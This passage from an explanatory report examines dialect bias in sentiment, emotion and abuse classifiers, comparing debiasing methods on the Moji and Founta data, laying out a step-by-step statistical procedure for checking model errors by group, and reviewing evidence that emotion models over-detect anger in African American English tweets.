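| Sad, AAE | 10% | 25% | Wrong |
| Sad, mainstream | 40% | 25% | Right |

A model that predicted a tweet's sentiment from its dialect alone would be right on about 80% of the training tweets. Elazar and Goldberg's software recognised the dialect 84% of the time, and even at that rate the shortcut would be right about 70% of the time. When they trained on data with equal numbers of all four combinations of dialect and sentiment, they achieved only 67.4% accuracy on sentiment. The words of a short tweet are often a poor guide to its mood, so dialect can be the more useful cue in training. On the test set, the shortcut would be right only about half the time.

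Real models use both the shortcut and, to some extent, the words. With ordinary training, Shen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 72.1% and a gap of 40.2 points. The gap is the root mean square of two differences between the dialects, one in the share of happy tweets that the model labels correctly and the other in the share of sad tweets. A model would produce almost exactly these figures if it correctly labelled 92% of happy AAE tweets and sad mainstream tweets but only 52% of sad AAE tweets and happy mainstream tweets. It would label 70% of AAE tweets and 30% of mainstream tweets as happy, when the true share is 50% for both.

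If the test tweets had the same uneven mix as the training tweets, that model's accuracy would be 84%, and the score would hide the problem. A test set drawn at random from the same source as the training data has this same mix. The balanced test set exposes the shortcut because it contains as many tweets that break the pattern as follow it.

Moji's skew is artificial, and real data may be less skewed. The emoji labels are also imprecise. Elazar and Goldberg found that many of the tweets their model got wrong were ambiguous, such as "You make me so angry, yet you make me so happy." If speakers of one dialect more often used a crying face to mean laughter, their tweets would be mislabeled more often, and the benchmark would count some correct readings as errors.

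### Repairing a skewed training set

When skew is the only problem, simple repairs that stop dialect from predicting the label work well. One is to discard tweets until all four combinations are equally common, which in Moji means keeping 40,000 of the 100,000. Another is to keep every tweet but give each one from the rare combinations four times the weight.

Fairness-aware training builds the comparison between groups into the quantity that the computer minimises, known as the loss. Shen and colleagues used

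total loss = average loss + λ × the sum of |loss for one dialect within a label − loss for that label overall|.

The second part grows whenever the model does worse on, for example, sad AAE tweets than on sad tweets in general. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much this part counts relative to average performance. These are the results on the balanced test set.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
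|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 40.2 |
| Repeatedly removing dialect information | 72.8 | 36.8 |
| Adversarial | 74.5 | 30.6 |
| Discarding tweets | 76.2 | 15.0 |
| Reweighting tweets | 76.2 | 14.7 |
| Fairness-aware | 75.0 | 10.8 |

Fairness-aware training left the smallest gap but was about one point less accurate than reweighting. Every method was also more accurate than ordinary training, but only because the test set was balanced. On tweets with the same skew as the training data, a model that stopped using the shortcut would probably be less accurate, which may discourage developers who test only on such tweets from using these methods. None of the methods closed the gap, and all of them require knowing the dialect of each training tweet.

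Adversarial training did much worse. The developer adds a second network, the adversary, and trains it to predict the dialect from the main model's internal representation of a tweet. The main model learns to classify sentiment while making the adversary fail. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the adversary ended up at 49% accuracy, no better than chance. But a fresh network trained on the finished representations identified the dialect 56% of the time, and almost 60% of the time on new tweets. Training had kept the original adversary from detecting the dialect without removing it from the representations. Sentiment accuracy also fell from 67.4% to 64.7%. Elazar and Goldberg advise against relying on this method to guarantee fairness.

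### Repairing wrong labels

Abuse detection is harder to fix because the data are skewed and many of the labels are probably wrong. Three teams tried different methods on the Founta data.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared three other approaches. The first trained the main model together with a helper given only the estimated dialect, so that the main model would rely on other clues, and then discarded the helper. The second kept only the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to learn. The third changed suspicious labels. It used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English, and if a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, it relabelled the original as harmless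 too. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic.

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) combines two classifiers. If the general classifier flags a tweet that appears to be in AAE, a second classifier with extra training on AAE tweets makes the final decision.

| Method | Team | False positive rate on AAE (%) | Overall performance (%) |
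|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Xia and colleagues | 20.9 → 17.7 | Accuracy 81.2 → 80.3 |
| Training with a helper | Zhou and colleagues | 16.8 → 16.1 | F1 92.3 → 92.3 |
| Filtering | Zhou and colleagues | 16.8 → 13.7 | F1 92.3 → 92.6 |
| Relabelling | Zhou and colleagues | 16.8 → 12.7 | F1 92.3 → 91.6 |
| Two classifiers | Halevy and colleagues | 22.9 → 18.3 | Accuracy 94.3 → 94.3 |

The teams defined abuse and AAE somewhat differently, so only the change within each row is meaningful. All five methods reduced false positives with little apparent downside, but the gains look less reliable on closer examination.

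The test sets contain hardly any harmless AAE tweets. Halevy and colleagues' test set from the Founta data had 117 AAE tweets, of which only about 17 were labeled harmless. Their improvement of 4.6 points, averaged over ten training runs, amounts to less than one of those 17 tweets. Xia and colleagues also tried their method on the Davidson data, where false positives for offensiveness rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. They attribute this to the small test set, which had just 49 harmless AAE tweets, so the rise amounts to about two tweets.

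For a stronger test, Zhou and colleagues ran their models on 12,000 tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The original model flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users, a ratio of 1.74. Filtering raised the ratio to 1.84, although it had looked good on the Founta test set. Relabelling lowered it to 1.53, with 10.6% and 6.9% flagged. The comparison assumes that both groups write abusive tweets equally often, but it doesn't depend on the annotators' labels, so it is good evidence that relabelling had an effect the other methods did not.

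That makes sense, because the other methods leave the wrong labels in place. If annotators have marked a friendly greeting as abuse, a model that matches their labels equally often for both dialects is still wrong about the greeting. Wrong labels also distort measurements of how much a repair hurts performance. Relabelling lowered F1 by 0.7 points, but part of that drop may come from cases where the model was right and the test label was wrong. Halevy and colleagues examined the 17 AAE tweets that their system got "wrong" in one run and concluded that the annotators had mislabelled six.

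Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the labels changed by machine and agreed with 84% of them. They warn against using the method in practice because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE in training and might add offensive language when rewriting a tweet. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets.

A correction for dialect bias can also remove too many flags. In Halevy and colleagues' system, the second classifier can withdraw a flag but can't add one. On a combined collection of hate speech, the system missed 79.5% of the AAE tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, up from 52.4% for the general classifier alone. Some of those labels were presumably wrong, but a platform that used the system might leave more real abuse online.

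### What newer work has found

*Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) describes a method that reduces the gap on Moji further. It first trains one network to recognise dialect, then trains a sentiment classifier whose internal representation is as statistically independent of the first network's as possible. The gap fell from 38.8 points to 8.6, and accuracy rose from 72.3% to 75.2%. But a separate classifier could recover the dialect from the sentiment model 86.9% of the time, almost as often as after ordinary training (87.9%). A model can therefore contain plenty of information about dialect without making very different errors for each group. This is reassuring, because a model needs to recognise AAE to read it correctly.

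Other researchers still try to erase the dialect, but doing so can also make the model worse at judging sentiment. In one series of tests in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), stronger erasure reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the dialect from 74.3% to 56.6%, but sentiment accuracy also fell, from 73.7% to 68.6%. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) found that this trade-off gets worse when the data are skewed, with 80% of the happy tweets in AAE and 80% of the sad ones in mainstream English. Erasure therefore works least well on the kind of data that teaches a model to use dialect as a shortcut for predicting sentiment.

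All this work relies on old tweets. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, still takes its sentiment benchmark from the collection that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* left Moji out of its tests with a newer language model because its researchers had only numerical representations of the tweets, not the text. Recent progress has therefore mostly been in repairing an older kind of classifier. A chatbot prompted to label sentiment has not trained on Moji's lopsided mix, so it has no reason to have learned that particular shortcut, but it could have learned similar associations from the web.

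## How is a sub-population check carried out?

A sub-population check measures a model's errors separately for each group of writers and tests whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. In the invented example used below, a health department plans to run a sentiment model over English tweets about a new vaccine and send outreach workers to the communities whose tweets it rates most negative. The department wants to know whether the model is as accurate on tweets in African American English (AAE) as on other tweets.

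### Step 1: State the use and the costly error

For this department, false positives (harmless tweets marked as negative) do more harm than missed negative tweets, because they make a community look hostile when it isn't. If the department used the same model to find complaints about side effects, missed complaints would do more harm.

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, expresses this judgement as a number. The team gives each kind of error a cost, and the gap between two groups is the difference in their average cost per text. Suppose that in 1,000 tweets from each group, the model makes 60 misses and 70 false positives for the first group, and 10 misses and 120 false positives for the second. If every error costs 1, both groups average 0.13, so there is no gap. If a false positive costs 3 and a miss still costs 1, the averages are 0.27 and 0.37. The department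 should set the costs before it sees any results, because otherwise it could choose costs that make the model look fairer.

### Step 2: Define the groups

The best way to learn who speaks African American English (AAE) is to ask the people who wrote the tweets. Few tweet collections record their writers' dialects, so in most checks researchers guess from the wording, often with TwitterAAE, the model and tweet collection that Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016.

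"Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media" uses geotagged tweets from 2013 and matches each to the census block group it was sent from, an area that typically holds 600 to 3,000 people. Removing retweets, tweets with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. The paper then calculates, for each user, the average shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user tweeted from.

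From this the model learned four word lists, one for each population group, with a probability for every word. It assigns each word in a tweet to one of the lists and keeps revising the assignments until they settle. The chance that a word goes to a particular list is proportional to

A group's weight for a word is (how common the word is in that group's word list) × (number of the tweet's other words in that list + 10 × that group's share of the author's neighbourhood).

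Suppose an author's neighbourhood is 30% Black and a tweet has eight other words. If none of the eight is in the list for Black neighbourhoods, the second factor is 0 + 3, out of a total of 18 across all four lists. If six are, it is 6 + 3, or half the total. Wording can therefore outweigh location, and one author can write some tweets in AAE and others in mainstream English. The finished model can also score a new tweet from its words alone, which is how the department would use it.

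Blodgett and colleagues created two clear groups by keeping only users with at least 80% of their words in the Black-aligned or the white-aligned list, and under 5% in the other two lists combined. This gave 830,000 Black-aligned and 7.3 million white-aligned tweets. About 86% of the tweets fell into neither group, so a check on this collection compares the two ends of a range and omits most of what lies between.

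The lists pick up real features of AAE. Of 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to AAE pronunciation, 30 were more common in the Black-aligned list. Habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was 12 times as common in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones. But a stricter cut-off does not necessarily select stronger AAE. Three AAE constructions were most frequent in tweets that scored 70% to 80% and less frequent above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are short.

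Dialect density measures how many features of a dialect a text contains, and can be used instead of a yes-or-no label. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* looked for about 15 features, such as a missing "is" ("She a nurse") or "done" for a completed action ("she done left already"). It scaled each feature from 0 to 1 and took the average. The department could use such a score to see whether errors rise steadily as tweets contain more AAE. A yes-or-no label would hide some of this variation, because it groups a tweet that has one feature with tweets that have either none or six. The features have to be chosen carefully, though. This score includes the n-word and phrases like "random-ass", so tweets with more apparent swearing score higher, and a model that is too sensitive to swearing will seem too sensitive to AAE grammar.

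Some groups are hard to tell apart by their writing. In *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English*, Srirag, Painter and colleagues (2024) asked a British and an Indian English speaker to sort online reviews into Australian, British and Indian English. Their agreement was only 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, mostly because Australian and British reviews looked alike. To identify groups like these, and most cultural groups and income levels, the department would need information other than wording.

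### Step 3: Draw a test set stratified by group

Suppose AAE speakers write 5% of the tweets, so a simple random sample of 1,500 includes about 75 of theirs. If the model labels 60% of those 75 correctly, the standard error, which measures how much the accuracy figure varies from sample to sample, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 75), or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*), which is about 11 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 49% to 71%.

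The department should therefore calculate the sample size before it draws any tweets. It picks the smallest gap that matters and the power it wants, meaning the probability of detecting a gap of that size if there is one. With 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of tweets per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Telling 75% from 80% takes about 1,090 tweets per group, or 2,180 in total. A simple random sample would need about 12,300 tweets to do the same job. With only 1,500, the department would detect the gap about one time in six.

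Ethayarajh reaches a much higher figure of 11,903 examples for a 5-point gap, even when the two groups are the same size. The calculation assumes the largest possible variance and uses a bound that does not rely on the usual bell-curve approximation, so the figure is better read as a cautious upper limit.

The formula also works for error rates, but each rate is calculated from only some of the tweets. False positives can occur only among harmless tweets, and distinguishing a rate of 10% from 15% takes about 680 of them per group. False negatives can occur only among negative tweets, which made up 11.5% of the vaccine mentions in METS-CoV. Distinguishing a false-negative rate of 20% from 25% takes 1,090 negative tweets per group, so the department would have to label about 9,500 tweets from each group. Distinguishing 20% from 30% would require labelling only about 2,500 per group. A sample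 of 1,090 tweets per group is therefore large enough to check false positives, the department's main worry, but would reveal only a large gap in false negatives.

Many checks have far fewer cases than they need. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing medical risk models, estimates that detecting a 5-point gap in its measure requires about 8,000 patients per group. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark was that large, and the median size was 308.

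Within each group, the department should draw tweets at random rather than pick clear examples, because a test set of easy cases can hide a model's problems with one group. Srirag and colleagues trained and tested models on reviews from several countries. With one-star and five-star reviews, the models' average F1 score was slightly higher on Indian English (95.0) than on American English (93.5). With two-star and four-star reviews, it was much lower on Indian English (75.6) than on American English (86.5). Part of the reversal may come from the mix of ratings, since two-star reviews made up 32% of the harder American set but only 15% of the Indian one.

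### Step 4: Have in-group annotators label it

People who don't know AAE may take banter for hostility, so AAE speakers should label the AAE tweets. A short quiz is a practical way to find dialect speakers. In *Multi-VALUE*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) asked online workers which sentences sounded acceptable, and compared the answers with published descriptions of the dialect each worker claimed to speak. The quiz took nine questions on average.

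*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, for example, uses 875 tweets labelled for emotion, half with high dialect density and half with low. The labels for the high-density tweets came only from three AAE speakers, while those for the low-density tweets also came from annotators who did not speak AAE. An emotion counted as present if two annotators saw it slightly or one saw it strongly. The researchers call the labels "silver" instead of the usual "gold" because a few people cannot speak for a whole community.

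When different people label the two groups' tweets, a difference in how readily they mark emotion can look like a difference in the model's accuracy. The AAE speakers generally marked more emotion than the other annotators, whichever kind of tweet they were reading. The department can test for such a difference by having its AAE speakers label some of the other tweets too. It should also shuffle the two groups' tweets together and hide the group labels, as Blodgett and colleagues did when they tested grammar software.

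At least two people should label each tweet, and the department should keep every label. If annotators agree on 90% of one group's tweets and 80% of the other's, the model may make some of its extra errors on the second group because those tweets are harder for anyone to read.

### Step 5: Report errors by group and by class

The department now runs the model and calculates each group's false positive and false negative rates. It can compare two groups' rates by subtracting or dividing, and the choice can change which model looks fairer. Here are the false positive rates of two invented models.

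| | AAE tweets | Other tweets | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6% | 2% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| Model B | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |

Model B has the better ratio, but it wrongly flags 300 of every 1,000 harmless AAE tweets, compared with 60 for Model A. Because the department wants to compare opinions, the difference between the groups' false-flag rates matters more than the ratio. If 11.5% of each group's tweets are truly negative and the miss rates are equal, Model A makes AAE speakers look 3.5 points more negative than others, and Model B makes them look 8.9 points more negative. A ratio better shows how unevenly a burden falls. If a platform deleted flagged posts, Model A would make harmless AAE posts three times as likely to be deleted as other harmless posts.

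Ratios also depend on whether one counts errors or successes. Model A leaves alone 94% of harmless AAE tweets and 98% of the others, a ratio of 0.96. For Model B the figures are 70% and 80%, a ratio of 0.88, so Model A now looks fairer on both measures. The simplest way to avoid this ambiguity is to publish the rates themselves.

With three labels, some mistakes are also worse than others, since reading praise as a complaint distorts a count more than reading it as neutral. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, illustrate this with scores from 1 to 5. An average gap of 0.12 could mean that 12 reviews in every 100 lose one point, or that three in every 100 drop from the best score to the worst. They therefore count how often each score changed to each of the others. The department can do the same for each group with a table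 of true labels against predicted ones.

### Step 6: Give the uncertainty

The standard error of a difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the model is right about 72% of 1,090 AAE tweets and 80% of 1,090 other tweets, the gap is 8 points, with a 95% margin of error of 3.6 points.

Large gaps show up even in small samples. Blodgett and colleagues used 100 tweets per group to test software that identifies how the words in a sentence relate to each other. It got 64.0% of these relations right in Black-aligned tweets and 80.4% in white-aligned ones. The standard error of the difference was 3.4 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

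The usual confidence interval for an error rate becomes unreliable when a group has few tweets or few errors. If the model makes no mistakes on 20 tweets, the interval is 0% to 0%. Wilson's interval, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses for each subgroup, is 0% to 16% for the same 20 tweets. In simulations for a different medical measure, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that the ordinary method was highly inaccurate in very small subgroups and became more accurate at around 200 cases.

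Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the department checks six groups for two kinds of error, making 12 comparisons. Even if the model treats all the groups equally, there is a 46% chance that at least one comparison will look significant at the 5% level, assuming the comparisons are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.4%. Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 438 tests, so they lowered their threshold to about 0.01%. A stricter threshold requires more data, so detecting a difference between 75% and 80% with 12 tests takes about 1,900 tweets per group instead of 1,090. The department can avoid collecting the extra tweets by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as leads to follow up.

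**Clustering by author.** Ten tweets by one person give the department less information than ten tweets by ten people, because the model may repeat the same error on one person's writing habits. If each author contributes *m* tweets and the errors within an author have correlation *r*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten tweets per author and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and 1,090 tweets provide about as much information as 390 independent ones. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Taking one tweet per author avoids the problem. If that leaves too few tweets, the department can calculate the interval by resampling whole authors.

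A prompted language model may label the same tweet differently on different runs. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The department can average several answers per tweet, but five answers about one tweet still count as only one tweet. If it later compares the model with a replacement, it should run both on the same tweets and analyse the difference on each one. The two models will probably mislabel many of the same tweets, and if their scores have a correlation of 0.5, using the same tweets halves the variance of the comparison.

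**Combined groups.** A model might do acceptably for AAE speakers overall and for people with low incomes overall, but badly for AAE speakers with low incomes. If a fifth of the AAE speakers have low incomes, that group writes 1% of all tweets, or 15 in a random sample of 1,500. *meval* (2025), another software toolbox, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes they combine. This prevents very unreliable estimates but leaves out the smallest groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) instead uses a statistical model to share information between related groups, and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases. Such estimates depend on the groups following a common pattern, so they could miss a problem specific to one combination.

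### Step 7: Decide in advance what gap blocks use

A significance test can detect a gap too small to matter, or miss an important one when the sample is small. The department should therefore set a tolerance, the largest gap it will accept, before it sees the results.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a check by a company whose software helps decide whether health insurance will cover a treatment. The company set a tolerance of 5 points in either direction and would conclude there was no meaningful disparity only if the comparison had at least 80% power.

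If the department adopts the same tolerance for false positives, its sample of 1,090 tweets per group, about 965 of them harmless, gives a margin of error of roughly 3 points on the gap between groups.

| Measured gap | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | Use the model |
| 4 points | 1 to 7 | Label more tweets |
| 9 points | 6 to 12 | Do not use it to compare these groups |

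In the second row the gap is real, because the interval excludes zero, but it may or may not exceed 5 points. A check with only 75 AAE tweets would often be unable to pass this test because its interval would be too wide. This is useful because, if the department asked only whether the gap was significant, a smaller sample would make it easier to report no bias.

The right tolerance depends on the decision. A 5-point gap in false positives creates a false difference of about 4.4 points in the share of negative tweets. If the department would move staff in response to a 3-point difference, it needs a tolerance below 3.4 points and a larger sample.

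The published result should state how the team defined the groups, how many tweets and authors each contained, and who labelled them. It should also report every comparison the team made, with its interval, including undecided results, since leaving those out would make the model look better tested than it is.

### Matched pairs: changing only the wording

The department can use real tweets to measure the size of a gap, but not to identify its cause. AAE speakers might discuss different aspects of the vaccine or write shorter tweets, and either could make their posts harder for the model to classify. A matched pair removes most of these differences because its two texts mean the same thing but differ in dialect or in one word about a group. If the model labels them differently, the wording must be the cause, as long as the texts really mean the same thing.

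### Template sentences

Kiritchenko and Mohammad generated the best-known set for sentiment, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which has 8,640 sentences. One template is "The conversation with [person] was [emotional word]". The person slot is filled with ten names typical of African American women, ten typical of African American men, and equal numbers of European American names. For each combination of template and emotional word, the researchers compared the average scores for the African American and European American names, which gave 144 comparisons per system. The teams behind the 219 competition entries received the sentences as a test set but were not told their origin, so they could not tune their systems to pass.

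Of the 36 entries that scored how positive a text was, 29 consistently scored sentences with European American names higher, four scored those with African American names higher, and three showed no significant difference. The average differences were about one hundredth of the scale or less.

A system can pass this kind of test by being erratic. When male and female versions were compared for anger, the entries with no significant bias typically had differences of about 0.04 within a pair, more than twice as large as those of many "biased" entries. These differences went in both directions and cancelled out, so a check needs to report the size of the differences as well as their average.

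Verdicts can also depend on a template's exact wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote 40 variants of seven of the templates, keeping the meaning but changing, for example, the tense or a synonym. When they tested one sentiment model for gender bias, 13 of the 40 variants led to a different verdict from the original template. In nine cases a significant bias disappeared, in three a new one appeared, and in one the direction reversed. A team that uses templates should write many of them and report how much the result varies.

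Translating templates can also change their connotations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who used matched pairs in five languages, note that the Japanese word *gaijin* means roughly "foreigner" but is more negative. A lower score for the Japanese sentence might therefore reflect the word's connotations rather than bias in the model.

A more basic limitation for the health department is that every template sentence is in mainstream English, so templates cannot be used to test how well the model handles AAE.

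### Rewrites by people and by machines

To test dialect itself, researchers can have someone write a mainstream version of a real AAE tweet. This keeps the AAE authentic, but it is slow, and the resulting sets are small. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) lists one with 2,019 tweets and another with 346 texts. Researchers can also ask AAE speakers to rewrite mainstream text, though people may write differently when asked to use a dialect.

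The same study built a much larger set, REAL-AAE, by using a Gemini model to translate 17,479 AAE tweets into mainstream English. It then ran sentiment models on both versions. A translation can make a tweet milder or angrier, in which case a different label may be correct. To check for this, the researchers used Gemini to translate each mainstream version back into AAE. They then looked only at tweets where a sentiment model gave the original and the back-translation the same label and AAE speakers had judged the back-translation natural.

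Across six models, the share of pairs with different labels was 15% to 53% before this filter and 13% to 48% after it. Changes of meaning therefore seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement. The filter can miss such changes, because one model did both translations and could drop a tone in the first and restore it in the second. Some of the disagreement has little to do with dialect. The least consistent model gave all three versions of a tweet the same label only 28% of the time, so it often changed its answer between two versions that were both in AAE.

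If the model labels the two versions of a tweet differently, it may have misread the AAE tweet, the mainstream version or both. Finding out which requires a human label for each version. With those labels, the department could compare error rates across the pairs just as it does for real tweets.

### Rule-based dialect conversion

Multi-VALUE, a system by Ziems and colleagues, converts mainstream English into 50 other varieties using 189 grammatical rules. One rule turns "He speaks English" into "He speak English". The system uses linguists' existing records of which features occur in each variety and how common they are. It applies a feature every time if the variety requires it, 60% of the time if it is moderately common and 30% of the time if it is rare. Because the rules are designed to preserve meaning, the department could convert tweets it has already labelled and keep the labels.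 The department could also switch on one rule at a time to see which feature causes errors.

Ziems and colleagues had 72 speakers of ten varieties check about 19,000 converted sentences. The annotators judged at least 81% of the changes correct for each of the 92 rules with enough examples, and more than 95% correct for 74 of those rules. But errors add up when a sentence has several changes, and only 66% of the converted Indian English questions were correct as a whole. The evidence for AAE is especially limited because only one of the 72 annotators spoke the urban variety.

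The team also tested models on question answering, though not on sentiment. A BERT model scored 77.2 on the original questions, 70.8 on questions automatically converted into Indian English, and 72.3 after Indian English speakers had corrected the conversions, so the automatic version slightly exaggerated the drop. By contrast, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites studies in which artificial AAE understated the effects of the real dialect. Both findings can be true, because the corrected questions still began as machine conversions. Comparing the two versions tests whether the grammar was right, but not what else a real speaker would have written differently.

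Multi-VALUE changes grammar, not vocabulary, so it would not replace a word with "finna". Its rules come from linguists' records of speech, not from how people spell online. These omissions matter a great deal for sentiment. For example, Multi-VALUE cannot test an everyday word that AAE speakers use as praise and others use as a complaint.

Suppose the department finds a 9-point gap in false positive rates on real tweets, but converting mainstream tweets into AAE grammar raises the false positive rate by only 2 points. Grammar is then probably not the main cause. The department could next ask AAE speakers to write mainstream versions of a few hundred of the misclassified tweets. If the model classifies those versions correctly, vocabulary and spelling are the likely causes. If it still gets them wrong, the cause may be the topics or the labels.

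## How well do models read African American English and other dialects?

Emotion models wrongly label tweets in African American English (AAE) as angry more than twice as often as other tweets, and they more often miss joy in them. This is the firmest result on dialect so far. The evidence on sentiment models is weaker because researchers have shown that a model may change its label when an AAE tweet is reworded in mainstream English, but have seldom asked AAE speakers which label was right.

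### Emotion in Los Angeles tweets

The result about anger comes from *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, which Rebecca Dorn and colleagues published in November 2025. They collected 5.8 million tweets sent from Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014, and had 2.7 million left after removing very short tweets and tweets with links. They scored each tweet for dialect density. Scores rose with the share of African American residents in the area a tweet came from (a correlation of 0.68) and fell with the share of white residents (−0.66), so the score seems to pick up AAE.

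The team labelled 875 tweets for seven emotions. About half scored 0.07 or more, although such "dense" tweets make up less than 15% of the whole collection. The three AAE speakers alone decided the labels for the dense tweets, while all twelve annotators contributed to the rest.

Three of the seven models tested agreed with people hardly more than chance would predict: a word list, Llama 3.1 (2024) and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 (2025). The other four were more useful. SpanEmo (2021) and RobertaGo (trained on data from 2020) are relatives of BERT. GPT-4o-mini (2024) is a small commercial language model, and Latimer (tested in 2025) is a GPT model trained further on oral histories, folk tales and grassroots publications.

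The table covers three of them. Each ratio is the error rate on dense tweets divided by the rate on other tweets.

| | False anger, ratio | False anger, average rate (%) | Missed joy, ratio | Missed joy, average rate (%) | False joy, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 12 | 4.0 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Latimer | 2.6 | 11 | 3.5 | 8 | 0.7 |
| SpanEmo | 2.3 | 37 | 1.8 | 11 | 0.7 |

RobertaGo's ratio for false anger was also 2.3. For false disgust, the ratios were between 2.3 and 2.9 for every model except SpanEmo.

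SpanEmo has the smallest ratio for anger but by far the largest difference. Among tweets with no anger, it wrongly found anger in 60% of the dense ones and 25% of the others. GPT-4o-mini's rates work out to roughly 19% and 7%. SpanEmo would therefore distort a comparison of anger between two communities far more, despite its smaller ratio. GPT-4o-mini's fourfold ratio for joy may also mislead, because the model missed little joy in either group and the ratio probably rests on few tweets.

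Latimer, which was trained on more diverse text, had slightly lower ratios than GPT-4o-mini, at 2.6 against 2.8 for false anger and 2.3 against 2.9 for false disgust. But the test used only a few hundred tweets, and Latimer's overall performance was slightly worse (an average F1 of 0.56 against 0.59). The comparison is weak evidence that more diverse training text helps, though it is a reason to run a larger test.

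### Why the average scores looked fine

None of this shows in the usual summary figures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. SpanEmo's average precision across the emotions was 0.33 on all tweets and 0.35 on dense ones, and its average recall was 0.82 and 0.79, respectively. GPT-4o-mini's figures changed just as little.

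Averaging recall across emotions can hide part of the problem. If a model predicts anger more often and joy less often, its recall rises for anger and falls for joy, so the average may not change.

Precision can also stay level for a single emotion, because it depends on how common the emotion is. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 ordinary tweets are angry and 400 of 1,000 dense ones, and that a model finds 90% of the anger in both. With SpanEmo's false positive rates, it makes these detections:

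| | Correct detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tweets | 180 | 25% of 800 = 200 | 47% |
| Dense tweets | 360 | 60% of 600 = 360 | 50% |

The false positive rate has more than doubled and precision has gone up.

Something like this probably happened in Los Angeles. The three weakest models all had higher precision on dense tweets. The word list's precision, for example, rose from 0.20 to 0.28. A model that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of tweets labeled with the emotion, so the rise suggests that annotators marked more emotion in the dense tweets.

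### Could the labelling have produced the gap?

One weakness is that different people labelled the two halves of the sample, and the AAE speakers marked more anger than the others. If they noticed mild anger in a dense tweet, it went into the labels, and a model that detected it got credit. In an ordinary tweet, other annotators could outvote them, and the same detection would count as a false positive. This makes the models look better on dense tweets than they should, so the real gap in false positives for anger may be wider than the published one.

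Any extra joy labels from AAE speakers would give the models more joy to miss and so exaggerate the gap, but the two sets of annotators did not differ significantly on joy. The other annotators marked more disgust in dense tweets than the AAE speakers did, so the gap in false disgust depends on treating the AAE speakers' labels as correct, which seems right.

The difference in the number of labels is harder to deal with. Dense tweets had one or two labels each, while the others averaged 3.4. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* gives two descriptions of how the team combined them. In the first, an emotion counts as present if one annotator sees it strongly or two see it slightly. Ordinary tweets, with more annotators, would then get extra anger labels and so fewer false positives, which would make the gap look too wide. In the second, the most common answer wins and ties generally count as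 the emotion being present. A single report of anger could then decide the label of a dense tweet but would be outvoted on an ordinary one, which would make the gap look too narrow.

Labels from one or two people also contain more mistakes, but anger that the annotators missed probably doesn't explain why SpanEmo's false positive rate for anger rises from 25% to 60% in dense tweets. SpanEmo detects 91% of angry tweets, so more than half of the dense tweets labelled "not angry" would have to be angry to produce that increase. This is unlikely, because the AAE speakers agreed more on anger than on any other emotion. Careless labelling should also have increased false positives for joy in dense tweets, but they decreased.

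So the labelling may have changed the size of the anger gap, but it can't have created it. The team could resolve most of the remaining doubt by scoring both halves against only the AAE speakers' labels.

### Swearing and neighbourhoods

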